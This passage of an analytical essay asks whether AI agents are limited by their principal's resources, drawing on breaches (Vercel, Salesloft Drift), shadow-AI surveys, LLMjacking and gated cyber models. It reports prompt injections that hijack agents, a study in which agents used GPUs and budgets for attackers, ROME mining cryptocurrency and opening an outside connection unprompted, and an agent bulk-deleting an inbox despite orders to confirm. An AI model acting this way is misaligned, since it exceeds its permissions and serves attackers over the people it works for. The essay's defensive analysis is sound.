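The agent can now do anything allowed by both the permissions she approved and the permissions her employer has given her. If she approved everything, it can read every message and customer record that she can. Her wealth makes no difference, and the tool may be free. In the terms of the first section, the firm lends her its access and she lends that access to the agent.

When an agent opens a record using an employee's access, the system often logs the action under the employee's name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable or to investigate afterwards. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* reports that the firm's network monitoring misses the data because it passes directly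 between cloud services. It adds that the agent may keep its access when its creator changes jobs within the firm, and that the grant lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool.

It is debatable whether the agent's principal here is the sales manager or the firm, but either answer is a problem for the resource argument. If it is the sales manager, a principal with almost no resources has an agent with a very long reach, which contradicts the premise that an agent has only what its principal has. If it is the firm, the premise holds, but a large principal has delegated recklessly without deciding to.

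### One employee at Vercel

In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts other firms' web applications, learned how much access an employee can give away with one click. It had been valued at $9.3 billion the year before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026). At least one employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office suite from a much smaller company, Context.ai. The suite's agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel was not a customer.

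In March an intruder broke into Context.ai's systems and probably stole OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over a Vercel employee's work Google account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder reached internal systems and read settings that some customers had not marked as sensitive, which can include passwords and keys. Vercel told those customers to replace their credentials and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the software packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October.

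Context.ai noticed and stopped the March break-in, but it learnt about the stolen Vercel access only in April, partly from Vercel. There may have been a warning on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro's timeline includes a customer's claim that OpenAI told it about a leaked key that day, though this rests on one account on X.

An AI agent that misbehaved inside the office suite would have started with the same permissions as the thief, though no agent misbehaved in this case.

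Large firms usually vet their suppliers, which is one reason to expect them to be careful. Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai, so that vetting did not apply. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap".

### How common this is

Tools like the office suite are a form of shadow AI, meaning AI tools and agents that employees use for work without their employer's approval. Most figures on shadow AI come from companies that sell protection against it.

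Nudge Security, which sells software for managing AI and other online tools, automatically collects data from its customers' systems. In its November 2026 figures, reported by Help Net Security, the median organisation with any AI agents had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on at least two platforms, each with its own permissions for the security staff to check. Nudge found at least one connection to an Anthropic product in 74% of organisations and to an OpenAI product in 67%. Most of these connections were OAuth grants, and the service they most often linked to was Google Workspace, which includes a firm's mail and files.

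Telemetry picks up connections that employees have forgotten or would not admit to, but it cannot show whether a manager approved them. Nudge says that agents often run on their creator's access but gives no percentage. The firms that buy its software may also be unusually worried about the problem or have an unusually large one.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports a March survey of 492 office workers and 292 executives in seven countries. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, 24% regularly. Okta sells identity and login software, and it surveyed only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so the share of all office workers is probably lower. The question also covers chatbots that cannot take actions. A more worrying figure for the argument that resources limit an agent's reach is the 16% who said they had given an AI tool login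 credentials or passwords in the previous six months.

Two-thirds of the American workers had used unapproved tools, but only 31% of the French and 32% of the German ones. The French and German figures are rough, because each country had only about 50 workers if they were spread across countries in the same way as the whole sample. But a gap of 35 points is too wide to be an accident of sampling, so shadow AI probably depends a good deal on local rules and habits.

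The survey closest to the sales manager's case is by BlackFog, another security company. Rowe reports in *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* that it covered 2,000 people in Britain and the United States in November 2025. Of these, 51% admitted connecting AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. Among presidents and top executives, 69% thought speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff.

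Inside a firm, then, the people most willing to take risks may also have the most access to hand over, since executives can generally reach more sensitive information than junior colleagues. The resource argument depends on the opposite pattern. But BlackFog measured opinions, and a chief executive who puts speed first may still have an assistant who handles his accounts carefully. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) attributes the same figures, 69% and 37%, to Teramind, which it says surveyed 300 security leaders. A survey of security leaders could not have directly measured frontline staff's views, so this looks like BlackFog's result repeated and should not count as separate evidence.

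Lenovo, which mainly sells computers, has less to gain than Okta from alarming people about security. It surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations, and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of the IT department. That is well below Okta's 52%, but Okta asked whether people had ever done this. Okta's figure for regular use, 24%, falls within Lenovo's range, which makes both more believable. There seems to be no independent count of the agents that hold an employee's access.

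### What stolen tokens cost

Lasting grants of access are a risk even when the employer has approved the tool. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many firms had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months*, intruders were inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that customers had granted.

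Google's security researchers found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thieves used these tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Several of them were security companies, including BeyondTrust, CyberArk and Rubrik (SecurityWeek, *Salesloft GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack*). Their own defences mattered little because the thieves used permissions that the victims had given to somebody else.

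Larsen and colleagues think the thieves, who searched the exported data for passwords and cloud service keys, mainly wanted more credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its access tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

A grant can open more than the permissions on its consent screen show. The systems that a token opens directly may contain passwords and keys to other systems, which may contain further credentials, and so on until there are no new ones to find. A grant that can only read customer records may lead to control of a server if someone once pasted the server's password into a support ticket. At Vercel the intruder took several such steps, from a Google account to other companies' keys.

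Narrow permissions did limit one part of the attack. On 9 August the thieves also used tokens for a feature that connected Drift to email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could not have reached other accounts in the same firms, because only those accounts had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began.

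### OpenClaw on an employee's own computer

In the Drift case, a company held the tokens, and the thieves had to break into that company. OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, keeps an agent's credentials on the user's own machine, which the user has to protect. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life, including mail, calendar and chat services such as Microsoft Teams.

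Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, found that some users had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Anyone who found such a page could read months of private messages and the agent's configuration file, which contains every credential it uses. They could also impersonate the user and alter what the agent showed him. A quick search turned up hundreds of exposed machines.

Hundreds of machines is a small number for such popular software, and it isn't clear how many of them had access to an employer's systems. But an OpenClaw user with a job can connect his agent to his work accounts as easily as to his private ones. His home computer then holds credentials for his employer's mail and files, and the firm's security staff may not know about that computer. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, thinks far too many people install OpenClaw on personal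 devices without isolating it first.

Experts can take this kind of risk too. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting the messages in her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Some people got OpenClaw without choosing it. On 28 January 2026 an attacker filed a public bug report on the GitHub page of the coding assistant Cline. The report's title contained a hidden instruction for the AI agent that Cline's makers used to sort bug reports. The agent's access, together with several other flaws, let the attacker add a malicious package to an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. A firm that had forbidden its programmers to use OpenClaw could still have found it on their computers.

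### Limiting what the agent gets

Security specialists' standard advice is that a firm should give each agent only the access its task needs, a principle called least privilege. The agent should also have its own identity, and its access should expire or be easy to revoke.

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, is hard to apply because an agent's tasks keep changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a common kind of broad token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can reach. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. The extra access is dangerous because the agent might follow instructions hidden in what it reads. In one reported case, a malicious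 instruction in a public project led an agent to copy its user's private code and publish it. A narrow token would have prevented this, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a bug, which requires permission to write. Most people would rather approve everything once than approve new access for each task.

Parkinson and colleagues also cite a count of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to software projects), of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. The count doesn't rely on survey answers, but it includes any excess, however small, and workflows are not agents that employees have connected. Still, it shows how rarely people trim permissions when nothing forces them to.

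Giving an agent its own identity lets the firm see what the agent did and cut it off without locking out the employee, but it doesn't reduce the agent's reach if the permissions stay the same. South recommends credentials that name both the agent and the person who authorized it, so that both appear in every log entry. When the firm retires an agent, it should delete the agent's identity from every connected system.

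Expiry reduces the number of live grants a thief can find. In a steady state, that number equals the number of new grants a year multiplied by their average life in years. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each connect two new tools a year. If nothing expires or gets revoked, the firm will have 10,000 live grants after five years. If every grant lapses after 30 days, it will have about 160, plus those that employees renew. But expiry would have done little for Drift's customers, because a firm would keep renewing access for a tool it used every day. Short-lived access tokens do not help much either if thieves also steal the refresh tokens, as they did from Drift.

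### What elastic least privilege assumes

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system for agents whose needs keep changing. An agent starts with little authority and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set. Each loan uses points by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. For example, permission to read might use 1 point a minute and permission to write 3. The rate rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three things: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. If the agent has already had a share *φ* of the three, the system multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − *φ*). The multiplier is 1.5 after one of them and 3 after two. The third would make the rate infinite, so the system refuses it.

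In one simulated example, an agent with 600 points is summarising public bug reports when it comes across a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It starts asking to read one private project a minute. Each request raises the number of points the next one takes, and after eight projects it doesn't have enough for a ninth. About ten minutes later its points run out and it loses access to all eight. It is never able to publish anything, because it has already had both untrusted text and private data. The numbers were chosen to show how the mechanism works, and nobody has yet tested whether real agents would choose permissions that take fewer points when they can see how many each one takes.

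Some of the guarantees hold however the agent behaves, but only under four assumptions. The starting permissions must not already include a forbidden combination. Someone must have correctly labelled which data is sensitive and which text is untrusted. Credentials must expire on time, and the system must be able to revoke them quickly. The fourth and most demanding assumption is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the program that issues the permissions. An employee who connects her own tool to the firm's mail violates this assumption by creating a route that bypasses the program.

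The proposal also relies on the owner to set sensible limits, and someone who clicks "Allow All" is unlikely to. Even if everything works, the budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but this does not necessarily limit harm, because an agent can copy a confidential file in seconds.

### How far firms apply these measures

Only 34% of the executives in Okta's March survey said that their organisation always applies the same security controls to AI agents as to human staff. An agent with the same controls as the sales manager could still do everything she can. In a later Okta survey, 47% of companies said they knew about all the AI agents on their networks and 46% said they controlled the agents' access to company data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AlgeriaTech News reports that a survey by Gravitee, another seller of AI security, found that 21.9% of organisations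 treated agents as separate identities with their own credentials, while 45.6% relied on shared keys when agents connected to each other.

These figures come from companies that sell the missing controls, so they may overstate the problem. But managers may also overestimate their control. In Okta's March survey, 90% of the executives were confident they could see which AI tools their staff used, even though half the workers were using unapproved ones.

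An administrator can require approval before anyone connects an outside application to the firm's accounts. This takes much less work than the other measures because one setting covers every employee. Context.ai's statement suggests that Vercel's settings allowed its employee to grant the access.

Employees can try to get round a rule that they need approval to connect AI tools. In Okta's survey, 80% gave the ease of using their own accounts as a reason for turning to unapproved tools, and 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. Only 6% had not known that they needed approval, so reminding people of the policy would not change much. An employee who can't connect a tool may paste documents into a private account instead. This can leak those documents, but the rule still limits the agent's reach because the tool cannot fetch more documents or send email in her name.

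Administrators' control over access grants does much less to limit agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer. South points out that such agents bypass the usual controls on programs because they use the same screens as a person. The employee logs in as usual and lets the agent take over, so the administrator has no grant to refuse or revoke. The firm can restrict what its staff install on its own laptops, but not on the home computers where many of them also read their work mail.

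## Stolen cloud accounts and computing power

Some thieves steal the resources an agent needs to run, including computing power and access to AI models. Cryptojacking means using someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to earn coins by doing calculations for a digital currency's network. LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to AI models (LLMs, or large language models) without permission, usually through stolen credentials.

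An agent or its owner can end up using other people's computing power in several ways. A person may steal it for the agent, a stranger may talk someone else's agent into spending its owner's resources, or an agent may take it without being asked. The resource argument is about careless principals, so criminals who use agents don't necessarily refute it. A careless principal's agent that takes other people's computing power by itself would be a more serious problem for it.

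### The economics of stolen computing

Cryptojacking usually costs the victim more than it earns the thief. Miners compete for a limited supply of new coins, which usually makes mining on rented computers unprofitable, but a thief doesn't pay the rent. If a machine costs $1 an hour to rent and mines 10 cents' worth of coins, an honest miner would lose 90 cents an hour, while a thief would make 10 cents and the victim would pay the dollar.

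A thief needs many machines to earn much this way. The cloud security company Sysdig (2024) reported an attack that started more than 500 mining machines in 20 seconds. At the invented prices above, those machines would earn the thief $50 and cost the victim $500 each hour.

Free computing also helps an agent that earns money by permitted means. If the agent pays nothing for its model and machines, it profits from almost any income, so a business too weak to cover $20 a day in running costs could still grow.

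LLMjacking works differently because the thief can sell the stolen service itself. The thief typically runs a proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the AI provider without showing customers the stolen credentials. CyberInsider reports that customers' reasons range from personal use to getting around bans and sanctions.

An ordinary customer will buy stolen access only if it costs less than the provider charges. If it sells at a fraction *d* of the official price, a budget of *B* buys tokens worth *B*/*d* at official prices. At a hypothetical tenth of the official price, the hobbyist's $200 a month would buy $2,000 worth of tokens, enough for about 167 completed tasks instead of 17. Someone who has been banned by the provider, or who wants pictures that its filters block, might pay more than the official price.

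### From one break-in to a network of sellers

Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach one of Anthropic's Claude models. They had a program that checked whether credentials worked with any of ten AI services, and signs of a proxy suggested that they meant to sell the access.

Brucato estimated that such a theft could, in the worst case, cost the victim over $46,000 a day. Amazon's cloud service let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in each region, and $46,080 a day across four regions.

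By October 2024, Sysdig was warning that LLMjacking could cost victims more than $100,000 a day. ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats* presents this as a doubling in six months. But CyberInsider links the higher figure to more advanced models such as Claude 3 Opus, so the increase may reflect the price of the models thieves could use more than the amount of theft. Neither the $100,000 figure nor the earlier one is an average.

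Request counts are better evidence that LLMjacking was growing. According to CyberInsider, thieves sent more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's AI service on 11 July 2024 alone. They had also begun to enable models that their victims had not, so even a firm that had never used AI could be billed. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a rise in attacks over four months and complaints from victims on social media. Sysdig sells protection against these attacks, and its figures cover only what its researchers could observe.

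Microsoft has taken legal action against one group of people selling stolen access, which it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' keys, the strings of characters that identify paying customers, to make prohibited images with the OpenAI models it hosts. It sued ten unidentified people that December. In February 2025 Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

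Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and often sold several levels of service, and users. The group had collected keys that customers had accidentally made public, though Microsoft does not know how it obtained all of them. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group produced thousands of harmful images. Three of the seven users in the complaint do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so they may only have wanted cheap access. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case.

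The size of the operation is uncertain. In its complaint, Microsoft claims a loss of at least $5,000, which is the threshold in the law it relies on. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and thefts that might run into the millions. Microsoft published the message without confirming the numbers, and the writer may have been a group member trying to blame others.

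A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, mentions no arrests in this case. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in cases against two services that sold phishing kits.

There seems to be no good public count of LLMjacking cases in 2026, but Microsoft's list shows that stolen logins remain plentiful. Microsoft estimates that Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service it helped to disrupt in February 2026, had affected 96,000 victims since 2023, though most of their accounts probably gave no access to a paid AI model. The list also includes RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to criminals until Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in January 2026. Because such services exist, a criminal with little money may not need to steal computing power.

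### A three-hour bill

Sysdig reports that one LLMjacking attack, in which thieves use a stolen account to run AI models, left its victim owing $30,000 after three hours. A hobbyist who spends $200 a month would take twelve and a half years to spend that much.

A full day of theft at that rate would have cost $240,000. Sysdig's general figure is much lower, at more than $100,000 a day, so the three hours may have been an unusually intense burst. At $12 per completed task, as in the earlier example, $30,000 would pay for 2,500 tasks.

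One agent could hardly use so much so quickly, since at $6 an attempt it would have to make more than 1,600 attempts an hour. Thieves who resell access also have to divide it among their customers. If a proxy did have 3,500 users and drew Brucato's worst-case $46,080 a day from its victims, each user would get about $13 worth a day, or $395 a month. That is still nearly twice the hobbyist's whole budget.

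### How long stolen access lasts

The best reply to these figures is that most thefts can't go on for long. Providers set quotas on how much a customer can use, customers can set alerts for unusual spending, and anyone who notices a theft can cancel the stolen key. The loss is roughly:

**loss = rate of spending × time until someone stops it**

A hard spending limit can stop thieves even if nobody reads an alert. If thieves are spending $10,000 an hour and the person who receives the alert is asleep for eight hours, the bill reaches $80,000. A hard limit of $500 would stop them after three minutes.

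A hard spending limit matters even if no one steals the account. Cloud companies generally bill after the computing is done, so an account without a limit is a form of credit. A careless hobbyist who gives his agent such an account lets it spend more than he has, and it might do so before the first bill arrives.

Limits protect small customers better than large ones. A firm that spends $1 million a month on AI models needs a high quota, and a thief who ran up $6,000 a month on its account would add only 0.6% to the bill. That is too little to stand out, though it is 30 times the hobbyist's budget. Quotas and alerts therefore work well for stopping a theft like the $30,000 one, but much less well for detecting someone who takes just enough to run a few agents.

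Stolen model use is also harder to spot than cryptojacking. According to ADMIN Magazine, mining is fairly easy to identify because it keeps the victim's processors busy, but LLMjacking does not. The model runs on the provider's machines instead. MSSP Alert reports that odd logins or jumps in usage may be the only signs. A thief who uses the model heavily is noticed sooner, since he may use up the whole quota and lock the victim out.

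There is little evidence on how long thefts last. The $30,000 case shows only that three hours can be enough to do serious damage. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could use them for 12 days. In the Storm-2139 case, more than four months passed between Microsoft's discovery of the abuse and its lawsuit.

Access through a proxy can last longer than any of the stolen keys it uses. If thieves find five new keys a day and each works for four days, they will have about 20 working keys at any time. If customers cancelled their keys twice as fast, the thieves would have about ten, but the proxy would keep running, and its users might not notice that any key had stopped working.

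### Skill and intent

Breaking into a cloud account probably takes skills that a careless hobbyist may lack, but using one that somebody else has broken into takes much less skill. According to Microsoft's complaint, Storm-2139's software let "less sophisticated bad actors" use stolen keys without writing any code.

A better defence of the resource argument is that a hobbyist who leaves an agent unsupervised usually means no harm and has no reason to look for a criminal's proxy. He might still use one by mistake. The email to Microsoft's lawyers accused the sellers of falsely claiming that the keys had been donated, so some of their customers may have believed that the access was legitimate. An agent told to find the cheapest model could make the same mistake, although there is no reported case of this.

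### Getting someone else's agent to do the work

A person who wants free computing power may not need stolen keys if he can persuade an agent that already has access to use it for him. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this agent resource hijacking in *Beyond Direct Access*. In their example, a software project's agent is allowed to use the organisation's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to test official code. An outsider gets the agent to train his model on them instead, without ever seeing a password.

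To test how easily this works, the researchers had a language model write 300 scenarios, each with three versions of the attacker's request. The scenarios covered six kinds of resource: computing power, credentials and permissions, usage budgets, identity and authority, private knowledge, and communication channels. Agents built on OpenClaw received the requests in simulated workplaces that recorded every action. The researchers judged success mainly from these records, because an agent might claim to have done something it had not.

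They also asked the agents for the resource itself, such as the key or direct access to the machine. The agents nearly always protected it but usually agreed to use it on the attacker's behalf.

| Model | Gave up the resource itself | Used it for the attacker | Used it for the attacker, computing power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | 81.0% |
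| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

Attacks also succeeded outside OpenClaw, including 72.3% of those on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gemini's rate was lower, but safety concerns stopped it in only 4.8% of the attacks that failed, so the lower rate doesn't show that it was more careful. In 83.3% of the failed attacks, it never used the resource but did not clearly refuse either.

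These rates may reflect the agents' instructions as much as their judgement. The requests looked like ordinary work, and an agent that doesn't know who is entitled to use a GPU has little reason to refuse. When the researchers added a written safety policy to the agent's instructions, the success rate on OpenClaw fell from 84.1% to 57.1%. But the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from 90.4% to 64.6%.

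The researchers' own defence did better. It uses a small model to identify which resource a request would use, and ordinary software then checks whether the requester may use it. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time overall and 12.7% of the time when they targeted computing power, while the agent completed 89.3% of its legitimate tasks. The design needs a reliable way to identify each requester and a list of what each may do. A company can provide both more easily than a hobbyist whose agent talks to strangers.

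Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on two of their own agents on live services. One, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used its paid model access to run an evaluation for the attacker. The other, in a group chat on the workplace app Lark, used its GPUs to adjust a model for the attacker. Two successes against the researchers' own agents do not show how often strangers manage this in practice.

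Such attacks weaken the resource argument because they let someone with little money use a richer principal's computers without stealing a credential that the victim could cancel. They still depend on someone choosing to attack. In principle, a careless hobbyist's agent that was short of computing power could make the same request of another agent on its own initiative, but Zeng and colleagues tested only requests designed as attacks.

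### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The best-known case of an agent taking computing power unprompted involves ROME, a coding agent from research teams at the Chinese company Alibaba. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) describes it as an open-source model with 30 billion parameters. *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper, described the incident in a short passage, which drew wide attention only in March 2026, when the founder of another AI company posted it on X.

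The researchers were training ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred in different training runs. The researchers then checked the alert times against the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code.

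According to the paper, ROME used GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had not been instructed to do either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training.

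The paper does not report how much computing power went to mining, how long the mining lasted, whether it earned anything, or who would have received the coins. The Block suggests that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks, but the paper does not establish this. It calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but also says that it was unnecessary for the tasks and took computing power away from the training. ROME may have installed software that contained a hidden mining program, which would be consistent with records showing that the agent started the code. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

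Even if the paper is right about everything, ROME is a weak counterexample to the premise that an agent has only its principal's resources, because the GPUs were already available to the team training it. ROME used its principal's resources for a purpose that nobody had chosen, much as Leeson did at Barings. OpenAI's agents are a better counterexample because they broke into Hugging Face's machines and used strangers' leaked credentials.

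ROME matters more because it could have turned computing power into cryptocurrency. An agent's owner can switch off its computers, but he may not be able to recover coins that it has sent to an account he doesn't control. The agent could then use those coins to pay for computers that he doesn't know about. It would need to mine enough to cover their cost, and mining on ordinary rented machines usually loses money unless somebody else pays the rent.

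A hobbyist has less to lose from mining than a firm does, and is less likely to notice it. If an agent like ROME mined on his home computer, it would earn very little and add to his electricity bill. If it mined on a cloud account with no spending limit, he might not find out until the bill arrived, because he would have no team to compare firewall alerts with the agent's records.

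## Identity, trust and permission as resources

Standing, such as a doctor's medical licence, belongs to a particular person or organisation in a way that money does not. An agent can spend stolen money as easily as the owner could, but to practise medicine with a stolen licence it would also have to pass itself off as the doctor.

Proof of identity, trust and permission also have to come from other people. Cheaper tokens let a hobbyist's agent do more work, but his bank will still ask for his passport, and the extra work does little to speed up that check. A firm that has paid its suppliers on time for ten years has a record that a newcomer cannot match in a week, however many agents the newcomer runs.

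### Deals that depend on who is asking

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat rights as a kind of resource. Their examples include a licence to operate heavy machinery and access to private investments that American rules reserve for certain investors. American banks must follow procedures that let them form a reasonable belief about each customer's identity. Before lending to a small company, a bank looks it up in the state's register and contacts its managers to confirm that the applicant may borrow on its behalf. Many companies that make DNA to order also check which laboratory is requesting it.

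An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make contracts or owe damages in its own name. Any contract it signs binds either its principal or nobody. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. An agent therefore has to use its principal's standing. A hobbyist's standing is limited, because he has a name and a bank account but usually no laboratory, trading record or professional licence.

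The resource argument is strongest when another person has to decide whether to grant the resource. Capability then helps an agent much less, which eases the first section's worry that a more capable agent would get more resources and so raise the limit on what it can do. A more capable agent can fill in a better application, but it cannot produce a laboratory for an inspector to visit. Many of the most dangerous resources are of this kind, such as the DNA of a deadly virus, the controls of a power station or the authority to move a bank's money. The people who hold them have usually passed some check and have something to lose, so a hobbyist's carelessness would not give his agent access to them, even if tokens were free.

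Such checks work less well when a service has many suppliers. If each supplier independently turns away 90% of doubtful customers, an agent has a 10% chance of being accepted when there is one supplier, but about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being accepted by at least one when there are 20. Mona, the café agent in Stockholm, got its electricity by choosing a company that did not ask for BankID. Electricity and phone numbers have many suppliers, while the most capable AI model at any time has one.

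### Customer limits on the strongest models

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricts what most customers can do with it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

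The public version refuses to help with much of this work. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (requests designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software also monitors requests, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

Full access to the cyber functions went first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, though OpenAI would not name the companies. OpenAI gives further access through its Daybreak programme, which has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for testers who have permission to attack systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that Daybreak was for approved users only.

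The limits were still in place in November, when OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to an even narrower group. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as a version of Astra trained for authorised research into security flaws. A limited number of Red customers got it first, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* mentions additional identity and account-security requirements. OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If so, a hobbyist who got past all of Astra's safeguards would still have the weaker tool for most such tasks.

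Good standing can take the place of money. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies that have used its cyber models. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. A small water company might therefore get cheap access that a wealthy buyer unknown to OpenAI could not buy.

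Anthropic also reserves some configurations of its models for parties it trusts. AISI, a trusted testing partner, ran Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, that configuration is not commercially available.

Freely downloadable models weaken all these limits, because nobody can check the customer or withdraw the model later. Some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use such models with the safeguards removed. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's own downloadable model from which members of the public had removed most of the safeguards. Downloadable models lag the best closed models by about four months. If the lag is similar in cyber work, customer checks delay access to any particular ability by months rather than years for people who have not passed them, although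 the strongest current model remains unavailable to them.

### Persuading strangers

An agent that is good at changing minds might gain standing, since standing depends on other people's decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which produced 18,978 conversations.

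In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
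|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then had further coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

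The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from the amount of text it can produce. Falling token prices make that text cheaper, and a hobbyist could afford a good deal of it.

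In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each listener could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. Across the AI's 1,528 listeners, the increase comes to about £325.

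That money went to a charity people already knew, and the researchers had recruited and paid the listeners. An unknown agent asking strangers for money on its own behalf would have neither advantage. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A bank's trust in a customer has to last longer than that. But some valuable permissions require only one favourable decision, such as a click on "Allow" or the approval of a change to someone's software.

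### Fake identities on GitHub

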